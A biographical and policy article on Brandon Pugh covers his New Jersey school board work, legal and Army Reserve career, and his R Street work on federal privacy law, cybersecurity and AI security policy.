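# Brandon Pugh: career in law, cybersecurity policy and the US Army

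## Public office, law and military service before R Street, 2011 to 2021

Brandon Pugh is an American lawyer and Army Reserve officer who works on cybersecurity policy. Since June 2025 he has been Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of the Army, advising the Secretary and the Army Chief of Staff on all cyber matters. The Army's *About the Office* page still listed him in that post on 5 December 2026. From January 2022 to June 2025 he directed the Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team at the R Street Institute, a nonprofit think tank in Washington that promotes free markets and limited, effective government. Before R Street he spent about a decade in New Jersey, where he sat on a local school board, held office in the statewide federation of school boards, ran a training firm, studied law and worked as a lawyer for the state legislature. He became an Army lawyer in 2019.

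### Emergency management and the Moorestown school board

Pugh finished high school in Moorestown, a township in southern New Jersey, in 2011 and almost immediately began working for the state. He told The College of New Jersey in *Happy and Smart Students* that he had written to Governor Chris Christie after noticing that he was the only person under fifty at a conference on volunteering. He joined the Governor's Office of Volunteerism as an intern. Within weeks he was the paid head of its youth and collegiate service bureau, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From schoolboy to school board in Moorestown*. When Hurricane Irene struck that summer, the office's staff switched to emergency management, and Pugh traces his interest in the field to that storm.

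The job also let him take homeland security courses for free, and he says he took about fifty. Just before starting college he set up a firm, American Consulting and Training, which trained first responders and government officials and could bid for federal contracts. By 2013 he was also an instructor for the state's fire safety division, its office of emergency medical services and the federal Department of Homeland Security, according to TCNJ Magazine's *The student school board member*. In March 2015 the department named him a master continuity practitioner, a title for specialists in keeping an organisation's essential work going through a disaster. He told the college that only 300 people had received the designation in eight years. Most of what is known about the firm also comes from him. He spoke of training for "several federal agencies" but gave no details of contracts or revenue.

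In November 2012, when he was 19 and a student at the College of New Jersey in nearby Ewing, Pugh ran for the Moorestown Board of Education, the nine-member elected body that oversees the township's public schools. Six candidates ran for three seats, and Pugh narrowly won the third. He and his supporters had left campaign literature at more than 6,000 homes, and he credited part of his margin to ballots that former classmates mailed in from college. He described himself to The Inquirer as a fiscally conservative Republican who was reluctant to raise school taxes but committed to the district's academic reputation.

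Pugh thought that several rivals in the campaign were jealous of his age and had formed a joint ticket to stop him. Christian Moye, a losing candidate who ran operations at a clinical research firm and taught at the Wharton School, denied this. He said he had joined forces with David Weinstein and Dimitri Schneiberg to bring political balance to the board. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he found the comparison with Pugh "kind of insulting", because he thought a teenager without a college degree was underqualified to oversee a school system of Moorestown's calibre. When Pugh took his seat on 3 January 2013, he acknowledged that he had no degree but said he had the experience the job needed. He had attended board meetings and taken notes for more than a year beforehand, according to The Sun Papers' *Youngest member takes a seat on Board of Education*. At his first meeting as a member,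 he abstained on two items, including the re-adoption of the district's curriculum, textbooks and policies, because he wanted to know what he was voting on.

Early on, Pugh proposed selling sponsorships of school buildings and advertising space on buses to raise revenue without large tax increases. He also started a monthly online column, *Education Monthly*, to tell residents what the board was doing. Assemblyman Troy Singleton, who had invited him onto a citizens' advisory panel on education, attended the swearing-in and said he was already working on one of Pugh's suggestions, a state task force that would gather ideas on school-related activities in one place. Singleton hoped to get it to the governor's desk within about three months.

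Pugh's second election was much easier than his first because only three candidates, including him and Weinstein, ran for three seats in November 2015 (The Sun Papers, *Three candidates running uncontested for Moorestown Board of Education this November*, 2015). His colleagues made him the board's vice president at the start of 2016. He had also been president of the Burlington County School Boards Association since March 2014, and members re-elected him in May 2016. He received three levels of certification for board members at the same meeting, the highest of which requires 60 credits of training, a comprehensive exam and service in a leadership role. He had completed the work for all three within his first term, and told The Sun Papers that he knew of only one other person in the state who had done so that year.

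As Pugh explained in *Graduations, resignations mark June in Moorestown school district*, he became acting president of the Moorestown board when its president, Kathy Goldenberg, resigned in June 2017 to join the State Board of Education. He was to serve until a special meeting in July to choose a successor. In January 2018 he ran for president, promising better communication and more transparency, and lost to Sandra Alberti by five votes to four. Weinstein took over as vice president. Pugh reported the result in *Education Monthly* and noted that he would chair the policy and governance committee, as he had in 2017.

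Pugh's columns give a fair idea of his work on the board. In May 2018 the members present unanimously adopted a budget of $78.4 million, including $67.7 million from local taxes. The tax on the average home would rise by $92, or about 1.9 percent. The increase was a little at odds with his reluctance to raise school taxes as a candidate in 2012, but his column gave the figures without comment and did not say which members were present. His committee was then revising the policy on class sizes. It kept the numerical limits and proposed to specify what should happen when a class exceeded them, including a notice from the superintendent to the board.

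### The state association, law school and cybersecurity

On 20 May 2017 delegates of the New Jersey School Boards Association elected Pugh vice president for legislation and resolutions, a volunteer post with a two-year term, according to the association's *Brandon J. Pugh, Vice President for Legislation and Resolutions* (2017). The association, a non-partisan federation of the state's local school boards, trains and supports board members and lobbies for them in Trenton, the state capital, and in Washington. Pugh told The Sun Papers, in *Moorestown BOE member elected as VP for legislation/resolutions*, that he wanted to mobilise and train members more, increase visibility and strengthen federal relations.

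In practice he chaired the association's Legislative Committee, helped to run the Delegate Assembly, the twice-yearly meeting at which member boards set the association's policies, and travelled to county meetings to speak for the state officers. The federal side of the job took him to Washington in February 2018 for a five-day conference of the national association. There he and the rest of the New Jersey delegation met four of the state's members of the House of Representatives, among them Leonard Lance and Bonnie Watson Coleman, and the education staff of its two senators, as The Sun Papers reported in *Moorestown board member advocates in D.C.*

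He did all this as a law student. As a senior majoring in political science at the College of New Jersey in spring 2015, he had already said he wanted to practise national security law, which he called a very small field. In his first year at Rutgers Law School's Camden campus, he founded a National Security Law Association, and he brought in speakers including Caroline Krass, the general counsel of the CIA. He took courses in cyber warfare law and in foreign relations and national security law. In his third year he attended the American Bar Association's annual review of national security law in Washington, and told Rutgers Law School that the review's subjects ranged from artificial intelligence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. By May 2017 he was also managing editor of the *Journal of Law and Cyber Warfare*. He graduated in May 2018 and passed the bar exam that October.

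After the shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, the New Jersey School Boards Association appointed a School Security Committee, with Pugh as a member, to update its 2014 study of school safety. On 25 April, Pugh gave the committee a presentation, "How to Ask the Right Questions about Cybersecurity", which the association included as an appendix to its *Final Report* (2018). The report has a chapter on cybersecurity, and the association listed cybersecurity among the subjects of its 15 new recommendations.

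Pugh returned to the theme after moving to R Street, in an article for the same readers that gives the fullest account of his advice to school boards. In *The Important Yet Overlooked Role of School Board Members in Cybersecurity*, Pugh (2023) argued that board members need no technical expertise and should stay out of daily operations. He described their role as oversight, which includes making sure there is money for preparation and asking the superintendent about the state of the district's cybersecurity. He pointed to ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment, and to the September 2022 attack on the Los Angeles school district, where hackers claimed to have taken 500 gigabytes of data and the district refused to pay.

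Pugh gave school districts managerial advice. He said they should have a response plan for cyber incidents, since most have one for fires but far fewer have one for hacking. They should also check whether staff log in with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. He cited a Center for Internet Security survey in which 81 percent of schools had not fully adopted it. He also advised districts to check what their insurance covers, get to know the regional offices of the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, before they need them, and rehearse the plan in a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through their response to an invented crisis. His readers included board members, and he noted, citing the New Jersey School Boards Association's national counterpart, that 72 percent of board members reported keeping board documents in unsecured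 places.

Pugh's biographies credit him with cybersecurity guidance "sent to thousands of public schools" but do not identify the document. It could be the 2018 presentation, since the association published that statewide, though this is a guess.

Soon after law school, having passed the bar and unsure where his career would take him, he decided not to seek re-election to the Moorestown school board in November 2018. State officers must sit on a local board, so he also lost the state post, after about twenty months of the two-year term. In his farewell in the New Jersey School Boards Association's *President and Officers' Reports* (2019), he called the decision difficult and noted that he had served for his entire adult life.

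### Counsel to the Assembly minority

At 19, Pugh told The Inquirer that he might run for the New Jersey General Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, in seven to ten years. He went to work there sooner than that, as legislative counsel to the Assembly's Minority Office, which works for the Republican members. The office probably hired him in early 2019, since he was still unsure what he would do next in his report of January 2019 but had the job before his Army training began later that year. He stayed until he joined R Street.

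According to *Brandon J. Pugh, Esq*, the R Street Institute biography he supplied to Congress in February 2023, Pugh handled nearly all of the office's policy and legislation on cybersecurity, emerging technology and privacy. He also gave the 28-member caucus legal and policy advice on almost every committee's business, "from judiciary to commerce". Privacy and cybersecurity law later became his main subjects at R Street. None of his biographies names a bill that he drafted, amended or opposed, and the work of a minority's counsel is rarely visible in a statute. What he argued inside the caucus, and whether any of it became law, remains unknown.

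Several other entries in his biographies have the same weakness. He lists a fellowship with the Federal Bureau of Investigation without giving dates or describing the work. He also lists, without dates, a seat on the board of Rutgers University's cybersecurity program and a report on national preparedness training. There is no particular reason to doubt these entries, and other people's accounts support much of the rest. The school boards association independently recorded his editorship, his firm and his place on the Governor's Advisory Council on Volunteerism. But Pugh is the only source for the FBI fellowship, which his R Street and Army biographies both repeat.

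### Judge advocate in the Army Reserve

Before joining the military, Pugh brought its recruiters to Moorestown High School as a school board member. For 2018–19 he was an honorary commander at Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, a role the base gives to civilians to build ties with the surrounding community. He then applied to become a judge advocate in the Army Reserve.

Judge advocates are military lawyers who advise commanders and handle cases under military law, which includes offences with no civilian counterpart, such as absence without leave. Their work ranges from minor breaches of discipline to whether a commander may lawfully fire on a target. Commanders make the decisions in all of these matters. "Judge advocates are there to give them a framework," Pugh said in The Sun Papers' *All rise*. New Army judge advocates train at The Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and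 School in Charlottesville, Virginia, where Pugh studied criminal law, contract and fiscal law, national security law, and administrative and civil law.

The Sun Papers reported that Pugh graduated on 12 December, one of 117 in the 209th Judge Advocate Officer Basic Course, but did not give the year. It said his training began in the summer of 2018, which cannot be right because, by the same account, he passed the bar in October 2018, then took the Assembly job, and then left for training while the Assembly held his position.

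His engagements in December 2018 would also have been hard to fit into the last two weeks of the military-law course at Charlottesville. According to the officers' reports of the New Jersey School Boards Association, he spoke at county meetings in New Jersey on 4 and 6 December, watched the Army–Navy football game in Philadelphia on 8 December, and attended the association's staff party on 14 December. *Brandeis graduates bump into each other at JAG school* (Brandeis School of Law, 2024) gives the length of the course as 12 weeks.

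Judging by the class numbers, Pugh finished the course in December 2019 and most likely began it that summer. Suttles recorded in *Leading From the Top*, a set of Army photographs, that the 221st course graduated on 14 December 2023. That was twelve classes after Pugh's, or four years at three classes a year.

He left Charlottesville as a first lieutenant, with about six more weeks of training to do at Fort Benning in Georgia. The Army assigned him to the 244th Expeditionary Combat Aviation Brigade, at the New Jersey base where he had been an honorary commander. He told The Sun Papers that he chose the Army because it has the largest corps of military lawyers and so the most room to specialise, and that the Reserve let him keep his civilian job.

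Pugh later served as a paratrooper, though the biographies don't give a unit or year, and as an international law officer, a post concerned with the law that applies to military operations abroad. He was still an international law officer in February 2023. R Street Institute's *Brandon Pugh* page records that he had become a national security law professor at the Charlottesville school by the time he left R Street, so he changed posts at some point in those two and a half years. An announcement on DVIDS, the military's media service, gives his rank there as associate professor in the National Security Law Department. He kept the teaching post after his civilian appointment at the Army.

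His Reserve service also took him to the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the United States Military Academy at West Point. As an international law officer, he worked on what his biographies call its critical infrastructure resiliency project. This is almost certainly the institute's Jack Voltaic programme, which N2K Networks described with the same phrase in its podcast episode *Jack Voltaic* (2021). The programme runs exercises with cities, companies and universities to find out how a cyberattack on one service would spread to others and where the response would fail. It starts from the individual city, whereas most federal work on resilience starts from regional or multistate emergencies. Congress wrote the programme into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, according to the U.S. Army's *Cyber warrant officer leads West Point research program*.

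Pugh later became a nonresident fellow of the institute, probably in 2023 or 2024. The February 2023 biography mentions the project but no fellowship, while *Brandon Pugh, CIPP/US, CIPM, FIP*, a profile by the IAPP, the main professional body for privacy specialists, lists him as a fellow and still an international law officer. In his January 2023 article for school boards, Jack Voltaic is one of the two resources he recommends to districts that want to rehearse a cyberattack.

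## Directing R Street's cybersecurity team and the case for a federal privacy law, 2022 to 2025

Pugh joined R Street as a senior fellow and policy counsel on its Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats team, most likely in the second half of 2021. He was there by 24 January 2022, the date R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity* page gives for an article about antitrust bills in Congress on the news site CyberScoop. In the extract R Street posted as *Security fears over antitrust legislation raise looming questions*, CyberScoop's reporter called him the team's policy counsel and mentioned that he had joined in a critique of bills from the previous summer. That critique is probably R Street Institute's *Security in Antitrust*, published on 13 November 2021.

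The antitrust bills would have given outsiders more access to data that large technology companies hold. Pugh worried that these outsiders might have poor safeguards, or might already have been hacked without knowing it. The bill under discussion that January exempted steps a company took to protect security, but a company facing a lawsuit would have had to prove that this was its purpose. Pugh thought companies would probably take fewer such steps as a result. He also told CyberScoop that it was hard to discuss regulating access to data without a bill that dealt with data directly, and such a bill became his main cause at R Street.

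Pugh became the team's director in January 2023. The 2022 date for his appointment comes from an error in R Street Institute's *R Street welcomes Brandon Pugh as new director* (2023), which R Street published on 4 January 2023 with a dateline of 4 January 2022. Mitchell's *R Street names cyber policy director* (2023) reported the appointment in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity a day later. Pugh was still a senior fellow when he spoke at R Street Institute's *How to Pass a Federal Privacy Law* (2022), an online event in June, and in *Addressing security risks with smart devices* (2022), an interview that November.

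Tatyana Bolton was policy director at the time of the June event, though R Street did not name a predecessor in its announcement. She left R Street for Google, according to her George Mason University profile. R Street put Pugh in charge of policy strategy on federal and state data security and privacy, emerging cyber and national security threats, the effects of cyber policy on private companies, and the diversity of the cybersecurity workforce. He said he wanted the team to grow. At one point, his team included Amy Chang, Haiman Wong and Steven Ward, a privacy and security fellow.

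### The Belfer Center project

The United States has federal privacy rules for some industries and for young children, but no general law on what companies may do with personal data. States have passed their own laws instead. R Street, a free-market think tank, wanted a federal law, partly because it thought a single set of national rules would be less burdensome than dozens of state ones.

Pugh's first large project on the subject was a collaboration with the Cyber Project at the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's Kennedy School. Bolton led it for R Street and Lauren Zabierek for Harvard, with Cory Simpson, an adviser to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan national cyber strategy. R Street Institute's *The Path to Reaching Consensus for Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation* argued that the main privacy bills already agreed on most points.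 The bills differed on preemption (the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject), on whether individuals could sue companies, and on how much power to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The team wrote an article on each dispute, with options for a compromise that members of both parties could accept.

The researchers held more than 130 meetings with congressional offices, companies, consumer groups and privacy advocates. Pugh later told Congress that they had consulted over 125 entities, and both figures could be right if they met some groups twice. The researchers cited studies estimating that a patchwork of state laws could cost over $1 trillion in ten years. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws rose from three to five while the team was writing the Belfer Center's *Preemption in Federal Data Security and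 Privacy Legislation*.

Pugh and four co-authors published an explainer, *Federal Data Security and Privacy Law* (Zabierek, Simpson et al., 2022), before the articles came out. The explainer proposed several limits on private lawsuits, including a "right to cure", which gives a company the chance to fix a violation before a case goes ahead. Pugh's share of the work is hard to separate from that of the other four, but he became the project's main voice in Congress after Bolton left.

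In a letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, which R Street posted as *Comments for the Record* (2023), Pugh wrote that many of the project's recommendations had made it into the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in the summer of 2022. The timing is consistent with his claim, since the project's articles appeared at the end of May. But Pugh did not list the recommendations, and the project's leaders had described the main bills as "mostly aligned" before the ADPPA, so it is difficult to say how much the project changed.

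### Personal data as a national security matter

On 1 February 2023 Pugh testified before the Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce at its first hearing of the new Congress. The topic was economic competition with China, and members spent much of the morning on driverless cars, computer chips and the debt ceiling. Pugh argued in his five-minute statement that Congress should pass a privacy law like the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) to strengthen national security, a benefit he thought people underrated.

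In *Submitted Statement Before the United States House of Representatives*, Pugh (2023) pointed out that ordinary commercial data covers health and location as well as shopping habits, and that a hostile government can combine such records to identify intelligence agents. In the war in Ukraine, he wrote, data could help an attacker target disinformation or even physical violence. He quoted FBI director Christopher Wray, who said in 2020 that China had more likely than not stolen the personal data of any given American adult. China could also buy data, and outside regulated industries, foreign companies operating in the United States had no specific privacy or security rules to follow.

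Pugh expected China to keep collecting data whatever Congress did, but the four ADPPA provisions he singled out would limit how much China could get.

The first was data minimization. Under the ADPPA, a company could collect only the data necessary or proportionate to provide a product or service, or for a defined permitted purpose. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Yale and the think tank New America who testified beside him, gave the example of a flashlight app, which probably doesn't need its users' locations. If the app never records those locations, nobody can steal or buy them from it. When Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Pugh about the rule, he called it one of the key reasons the bill mattered to national security. He agreed with Sacks that it should not be so strict that it deprived new technology of data. Sacks was thinking of AI, which needs large amounts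 of good data.

Pugh conceded that bad actors would ignore the minimization rule, and that others would still gather public data or steal or buy private data. His answer was "effective enforcement". This works against a company with American offices and customers, but an American regulator can do little to a foreign intelligence service. Minimization therefore helps most when a law-abiding company would otherwise hold data that someone else could steal, and much less against a data broker or app that sets out to evade the law.

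He also wanted privacy policies to tell people if a company sent their data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or stored it there. Customers could then decide whether to go ahead, and some companies might drop the transfer to avoid awkward questions. This is probably the weakest of the four measures, since it relies on people reading privacy policies. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a related point at the hearing, saying that consent pop-ups were particularly useless for sensors without screens. As Sacks described in her testimony, a company can also sell data to an American broker that passes it on to China, and a notice to customers could easily leave that out.

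Pugh wanted baseline requirements for administrative, technical and physical safeguards to protect the data that companies still had good reason to keep. The requirements would vary with the size of the company, the type of data and the cost of the tools. He did not want them to depend on size alone, because some small data brokers had among the worst practices. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked which pro-growth policies he favoured, Pugh again recommended a privacy law, with lighter duties for "a mom-and-pop business on Main Street".

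The last provision was preemption. Pugh argued that a single national standard would let the country deal consistently with threats from adversaries, whereas states might set contradictory or weaker rules.

Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, said the danger to security officials was clear, but the risk was difficult to explain to someone like his 15-year-old daughter. Pugh replied that he would not want another country to know where he was or where he was going. He added that China was bad at securing the data it collected, as a breach of Shanghai police data had shown the previous summer. His objection to surveillance was fair, but he did not describe a concrete harm to an ordinary teenager. Sacks was more cautious about the security argument, writing in *Testimony of Samm Sacks* (2023) that China's use of combined data would mainly threaten people with security clearances or access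 to critical infrastructure. She also supported the ADPPA, but thought the larger danger might be economic, because Chinese firms could use foreign data to build AI products that sold better around the world.

Pugh wanted Congress to write the privacy rules itself. In his written statement he complained of "overreaching federal agencies" and cited the FTC, which had opened a privacy rulemaking with a notice of 95 questions. The official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Economic Danger Zone* (2023), attributes to him an answer that mentions the rulemaking without complaining of overreach, but this is almost certainly a misprint. Schakowsky had just asked two other witnesses the question, and the answer fits one of them, the economist Marc Jarsulic.

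### TikTok and other products

Several members wanted to talk about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government was then considering a ban, as well as a plan called Project Texas, under which the American company Oracle would store American users' data and outside auditors would check who had access to it. Pugh did not choose between them, but wrote that any action on TikTok would be "only a partial solution" because TikTok was one app from one country, and other apps, present and future, would carry similar risks. He wrote that connected devices carried such risks too, citing reports of baby cameras spying on children and robot vacuum cleaners recording people in the bathroom.

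Sacks went further and called bans on Chinese apps an ineffective way to secure Americans' data. She wrote that even an American-owned TikTok could legally sell data to brokers who might pass it to China's security services. Her example supports Pugh's case for a general law better than his own examples do, because it shows how the data could reach China even after a forced sale.

When Tim Walberg of Michigan asked how to secure a network whose devices were "compromised by design", Pugh suggested a baseline standard for connected devices and more manufacturing in the United States. When Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about children on TikTok, he called the existing protections inadequate but said the answer was a law covering people of every age. He repeated this in his letter to Bilirakis because some members preferred bills that protected only children.

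### The dispute over preemption

Preemption has met the most resistance of Pugh's four provisions. Maureen Mahoney, deputy director of policy and legislation at California's privacy agency, opposes it. In 2022 the agency's board told its staff to oppose any federal bill that would stop Californians from using their rights under the state's own privacy law, she explained in IAPP's *Taking stock of US House Republicans' proposed SECURE Data Act*. The board would support a federal law that set "a true floor" and let states go further. Californians could lose specific protections under preemption. Their state requires risk assessments and strict opt-outs that other states do not, according to an analysis Kozol co-wrote for the legal site JD Supra.

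Pugh does not seem to have answered Mahoney directly, but he addressed the issue when Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, asked him about the patchwork of state laws. "Preemption is key," he told her. He said small and medium-sized companies mostly lack the resources to keep up with constant amendments in many states, and that complying with one standard would still cost them something, but less. He thought the ADPPA had made good progress toward settling the matter.

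This argument about costs is reasonable, but his security argument for preemption is less convincing. He wrote that a citizen's data should be no less protected in one state than in another, but a federal minimum standard would also raise protection in the weakest states, without lowering California's standards. Preemption has the advantage only where state rules conflict, and he gave no example of a conflict.

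Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, raised a similar problem but was friendlier to the bill. In *Preemption of State Cybersecurity Laws*, Dempsey (2022) thought the ADPPA would be a huge improvement for the security of personal information but needed changes in a few key areas. Mitchell (2022), in *House privacy bill raises questions over pre-emption of state security laws*, reported that Dempsey wanted lawmakers to preserve strong state cybersecurity standards. Pugh's broader answer to critics was that no law would pass without compromise. The Belfer project's leaders had likewise urged Congress not to "hold out for the perfect law".

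### Federal privacy bills after the ADPPA

The ADPPA never received a vote in the full House, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, a few weeks before Pugh testified. Leaders of both parties on the committee said at the hearing that they still wanted to pass a privacy law, but the ADPPA's main successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, also failed. In a later *Statement for the Record* to the subcommittee, Pugh called a comprehensive law a top priority. In R Street's *Congress tries again for comprehensive data privacy bill*, he commented on a new draft bill and said that most Americans still lacked "even basic privacy protections".

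In February 2025, a few months before Pugh left R Street, the Republican leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee set up a working group on a comprehensive privacy law and asked the public for advice (Free State Foundation, *House Commerce Privacy Working Group Seeks Input*, 2025). House Republicans later proposed the SECURE Data Act, which borrows much of its language from state laws and would preempt them. In *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*, Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Congress to pass the bill because "national commerce needs national rules", much the same reason Pugh had given Cammack. Mahoney's agency considers the bill's preemption clause unacceptable.

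As of June 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, and preemption had critics on the free-market side too. That month, Harper (2026) wrote *Cartoon Preemption in Federal Privacy Legislation* for the American Enterprise Institute, comparing a clause worded to override every state law on privacy and data security to the boasting of Yosemite Sam, the cartoon gunslinger.

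## Positions on AI and cybersecurity at R Street, 2023 to 2025

Pugh came to AI policy from cybersecurity, and he thought the public debate about AI's dangers overlooked how much it helped defenders. On 28 September 2023, the R Street Institute announced a working group on AI and cybersecurity. Its members were to look at AI of every kind, including techniques much older than ChatGPT, and advise policymakers. Discussing the group in CyberScoop's *New working group to probe AI risks and applications*, Pugh said that AI had "tremendous value to cybersecurity" and that security systems had used it for years.

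### The working group and President Biden's order

The group had 15 members, including Pugh and two R Street colleagues, Amy Chang and Adam Thierer. R Street listed six others as advisory: three congressional staff members, including one who worked for Representative Jay Obernolte, and employees of Google, Palo Alto Networks and the security company Shift5. The remaining six came from Harvard, Berkeley, the Army Cyber Institute, another think tank, a software trade association and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the only digital rights group represented.

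A month later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The next day, Pugh and Chang approved of much of it in R Street's *Cybersecurity Implications of the White House's AI Executive Order*. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Pugh and Chang thought the standards would be useful if they stayed voluntary. They also saw promise in the plan for two federal departments to try out AI that looks for vulnerabilities in government networks.

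Pugh and Chang were uneasy about the order's reporting rules. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president authority over industry in emergencies, to make developers of the most powerful models share information with the government. They wanted to know which developers had to report, what the penalties were and who would see the information. Federal agencies had suffered security lapses, so the reports might end up in the wrong hands. Brookings' *How the White House's AI executive order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* also raised security objections to two short portions of the order. Pugh and Chang warned against rushing, since many deadlines fell within 90 to 240 days, and said regulators should not treat the order as "a blank check".

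R Street planned for the working group to last six months, but it ran for about nine. Haiman Wong, who joined R Street in November 2023, co-led it, according to a U.S. House of Representatives biography (2026). R Street Institute's *R Street Cybersecurity-Artificial Intelligence Working Group* lists seven articles from January to May 2024. R Street described them as "inspired by" the group's discussions, so the members did not necessarily agree on the positions in them.

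Pugh (2024) summed up the findings in *House AI Task Force Meeting on Privacy, Transparency, and Identity*, a statement to a bipartisan group of House members that Obernolte chaired. He said that defenders already had many uses for AI, that Congress should not unduly limit future ones, and that the security risks called for an "even-handed" response. In March 2025, he told another House group that the project had shown defenders "can have an edge" when they use AI. Chang was more guarded. In WE'RE IN!'s *Amy Chang on squaring cyber policy with real-world threats*, the host asked whether she and the group thought AI would bring more benefit or more risk, and she said it depended on the application and could "go either way".

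### Priorities for the second Trump administration

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, the R Street Institute published Wong and Pugh's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration*. The first half was about cybersecurity regulation in general. Companies answer to many federal and state regulators, whose security and incident-reporting rules overlap and sometimes conflict. No single body had the authority to bring the independent regulators together, so Wong and Pugh suggested that Congress give that authority to one, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director, which could then pilot a common set of baseline rules.

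The half on AI recommends that NIST tell federal agencies how much risk to accept when they adopt AI and develop ways of measuring how well a model withstands attack. NIST and CISA would together set standards for protecting training data from tampering. Congress would give priority to secure data centres run from within the United States and support retraining for workers without technical backgrounds. Wong and Pugh also wanted the Defense Department to expand its offensive cyber capabilities, partly to deter attackers. Nearly all the guidance for companies would be voluntary.

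### The March 2025 comments

The White House then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Pugh and Wong replied on 15 March 2025 in comments that the R Street Institute (2025) posted. They welcomed Trump's decision to rescind Biden's order, calling the order's regulation of private AI development "heavy-handed". In a footnote, they cited the commentary by Pugh and Chang, which had been much more favourable to the order. They also misdated the order to 2021.

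Pugh and Wong objected to uniform security rules because the risks vary so much between industries. An AI system that manages a power substation could disrupt the grid, a danger not posed by systems that analyse medical records or look for fraud. They wanted CISA, with the agencies that oversee each sector, to write separate frameworks for energy, finance, transport and other sectors. Companies would use the frameworks to guard against threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Pugh and Wong did not want the frameworks to become "compliance exercises". They also asked NIST for guidance on how much risk is acceptable in critical systems and where humans should keep oversight, a subject Pugh returned to at the Army.

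Pugh and Wong's second proposal concerned researchers who test AI systems for flaws. R Street Institute's *Advancing AI Security Through Strategic Governance*, an article from the working group, had explained the year before that some AI companies' policies discourage outside testing, because a tester may lose an account or face legal action. Pugh and Wong wanted NIST and CISA to define what researchers may do and to provide toolkits for organisations that have no security team. They thought this would let researchers work "without fear of liability", which seems optimistic. Guidance from either agency could help a researcher show good faith, but it would not change a company's terms of use or stop a lawsuit. The earlier article had called for "explicit legal protections", which would probably protect researchers better.

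Pugh and Wong wanted open models, which anyone can download and run, to be deployed securely rather than banned. Their example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Users could get round its safeguards, and chat histories leaked. Microsoft nevertheless offered R1 on isolated servers with strict access controls, so that researchers could try it without exposing sensitive data. Pugh and Wong wanted the Action Plan to promote this kind of isolation, along with monitoring for unusual behaviour.

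Isolation protects the organisation running the model, but it doesn't stop others from downloading the same model and misusing it. Pugh and Wong were less firmly against restrictions than their heading, "secure deployment over blanket bans", suggests, since earlier in the comments they recommended "exploring necessary restrictions" on foreign models like DeepSeek's.

They opposed licensing or certification for open models and instead proposed a voluntary checklist for developers. It might include rigorous testing before release, a record of where a model came from, and extra safeguards for uses such as critical infrastructure.

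Finally, they suggested scaling liability protection to risk. The developer of a low-risk open model, such as an educational tool, would have a broad shield against lawsuits over what other people did with it. They did not say what liability the developer of a high-risk model would face. R Street Institute's *Balancing Risk and Reward*, another of the working group's articles, had said that a company selling AI for medical diagnosis might face stricter liability than one using AI to personalise advertisements. It had also conceded that risk tiers could be ambiguous and might favour large companies. Open models make the ambiguity worse, since the same general-purpose model can tutor a child or help to write malware, and its developer can't know in advance how people will use it.

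### AI security and "AI safety"

Pugh and Wong supported AI security, by which they meant protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and thought AI needed it to succeed. They put the word "safety" in quotation marks and wrote that concerns about it had often served to justify "overly cautious or restrictive policies". They credited the distinction between security and safety to Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that February that "hand wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They also wanted the United States to promote security standards abroad, partly to counter foreign governments' "restrictive 'AI safety' measures".

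R Street had been friendlier to the term a year earlier. In May 2024 its *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance* recommended that the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium be "encouraged and appropriately funded". In January 2025 Wong and Pugh still wanted NIST to help states with "security and safety concerns" about AI. It is hard to tell how much of the later shift came from a change of mind and how much from tact towards an administration that disliked the word.

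The distinction leaves out many risks, such as an AI system giving a wrong diagnosis, or carrying out a task in a way its developer never intended, when nobody has attacked it. A model can also have dangerous abilities even if it is well protected against theft and tampering. Pugh and Wong discussed the use of AI by criminals and hostile states, but mainly proposed better defence and an American lead in the technology. They said little about when a model's abilities should make its developer hesitate. They had limited themselves to privacy and cybersecurity, though, and Thierer covered wider questions of AI governance in a separate submission.

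The omission matters more now than it did in March 2025. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned that frontier models with "remarkable cyber capabilities" had emerged and left little time to fix weaknesses in American defences.

### The case for binding rules

Others wanted the government to regulate security and safety together. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, argued for a comprehensive regulatory framework in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo for the next administration. It thought such a framework would strengthen public trust and American leadership in AI, much the same benefits that Pugh and Wong expected from voluntary guidance. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had gone further in September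 2023. They proposed having an independent body license AI developers and making companies legally accountable for harm, according to *Enabling Principles for AI Governance* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

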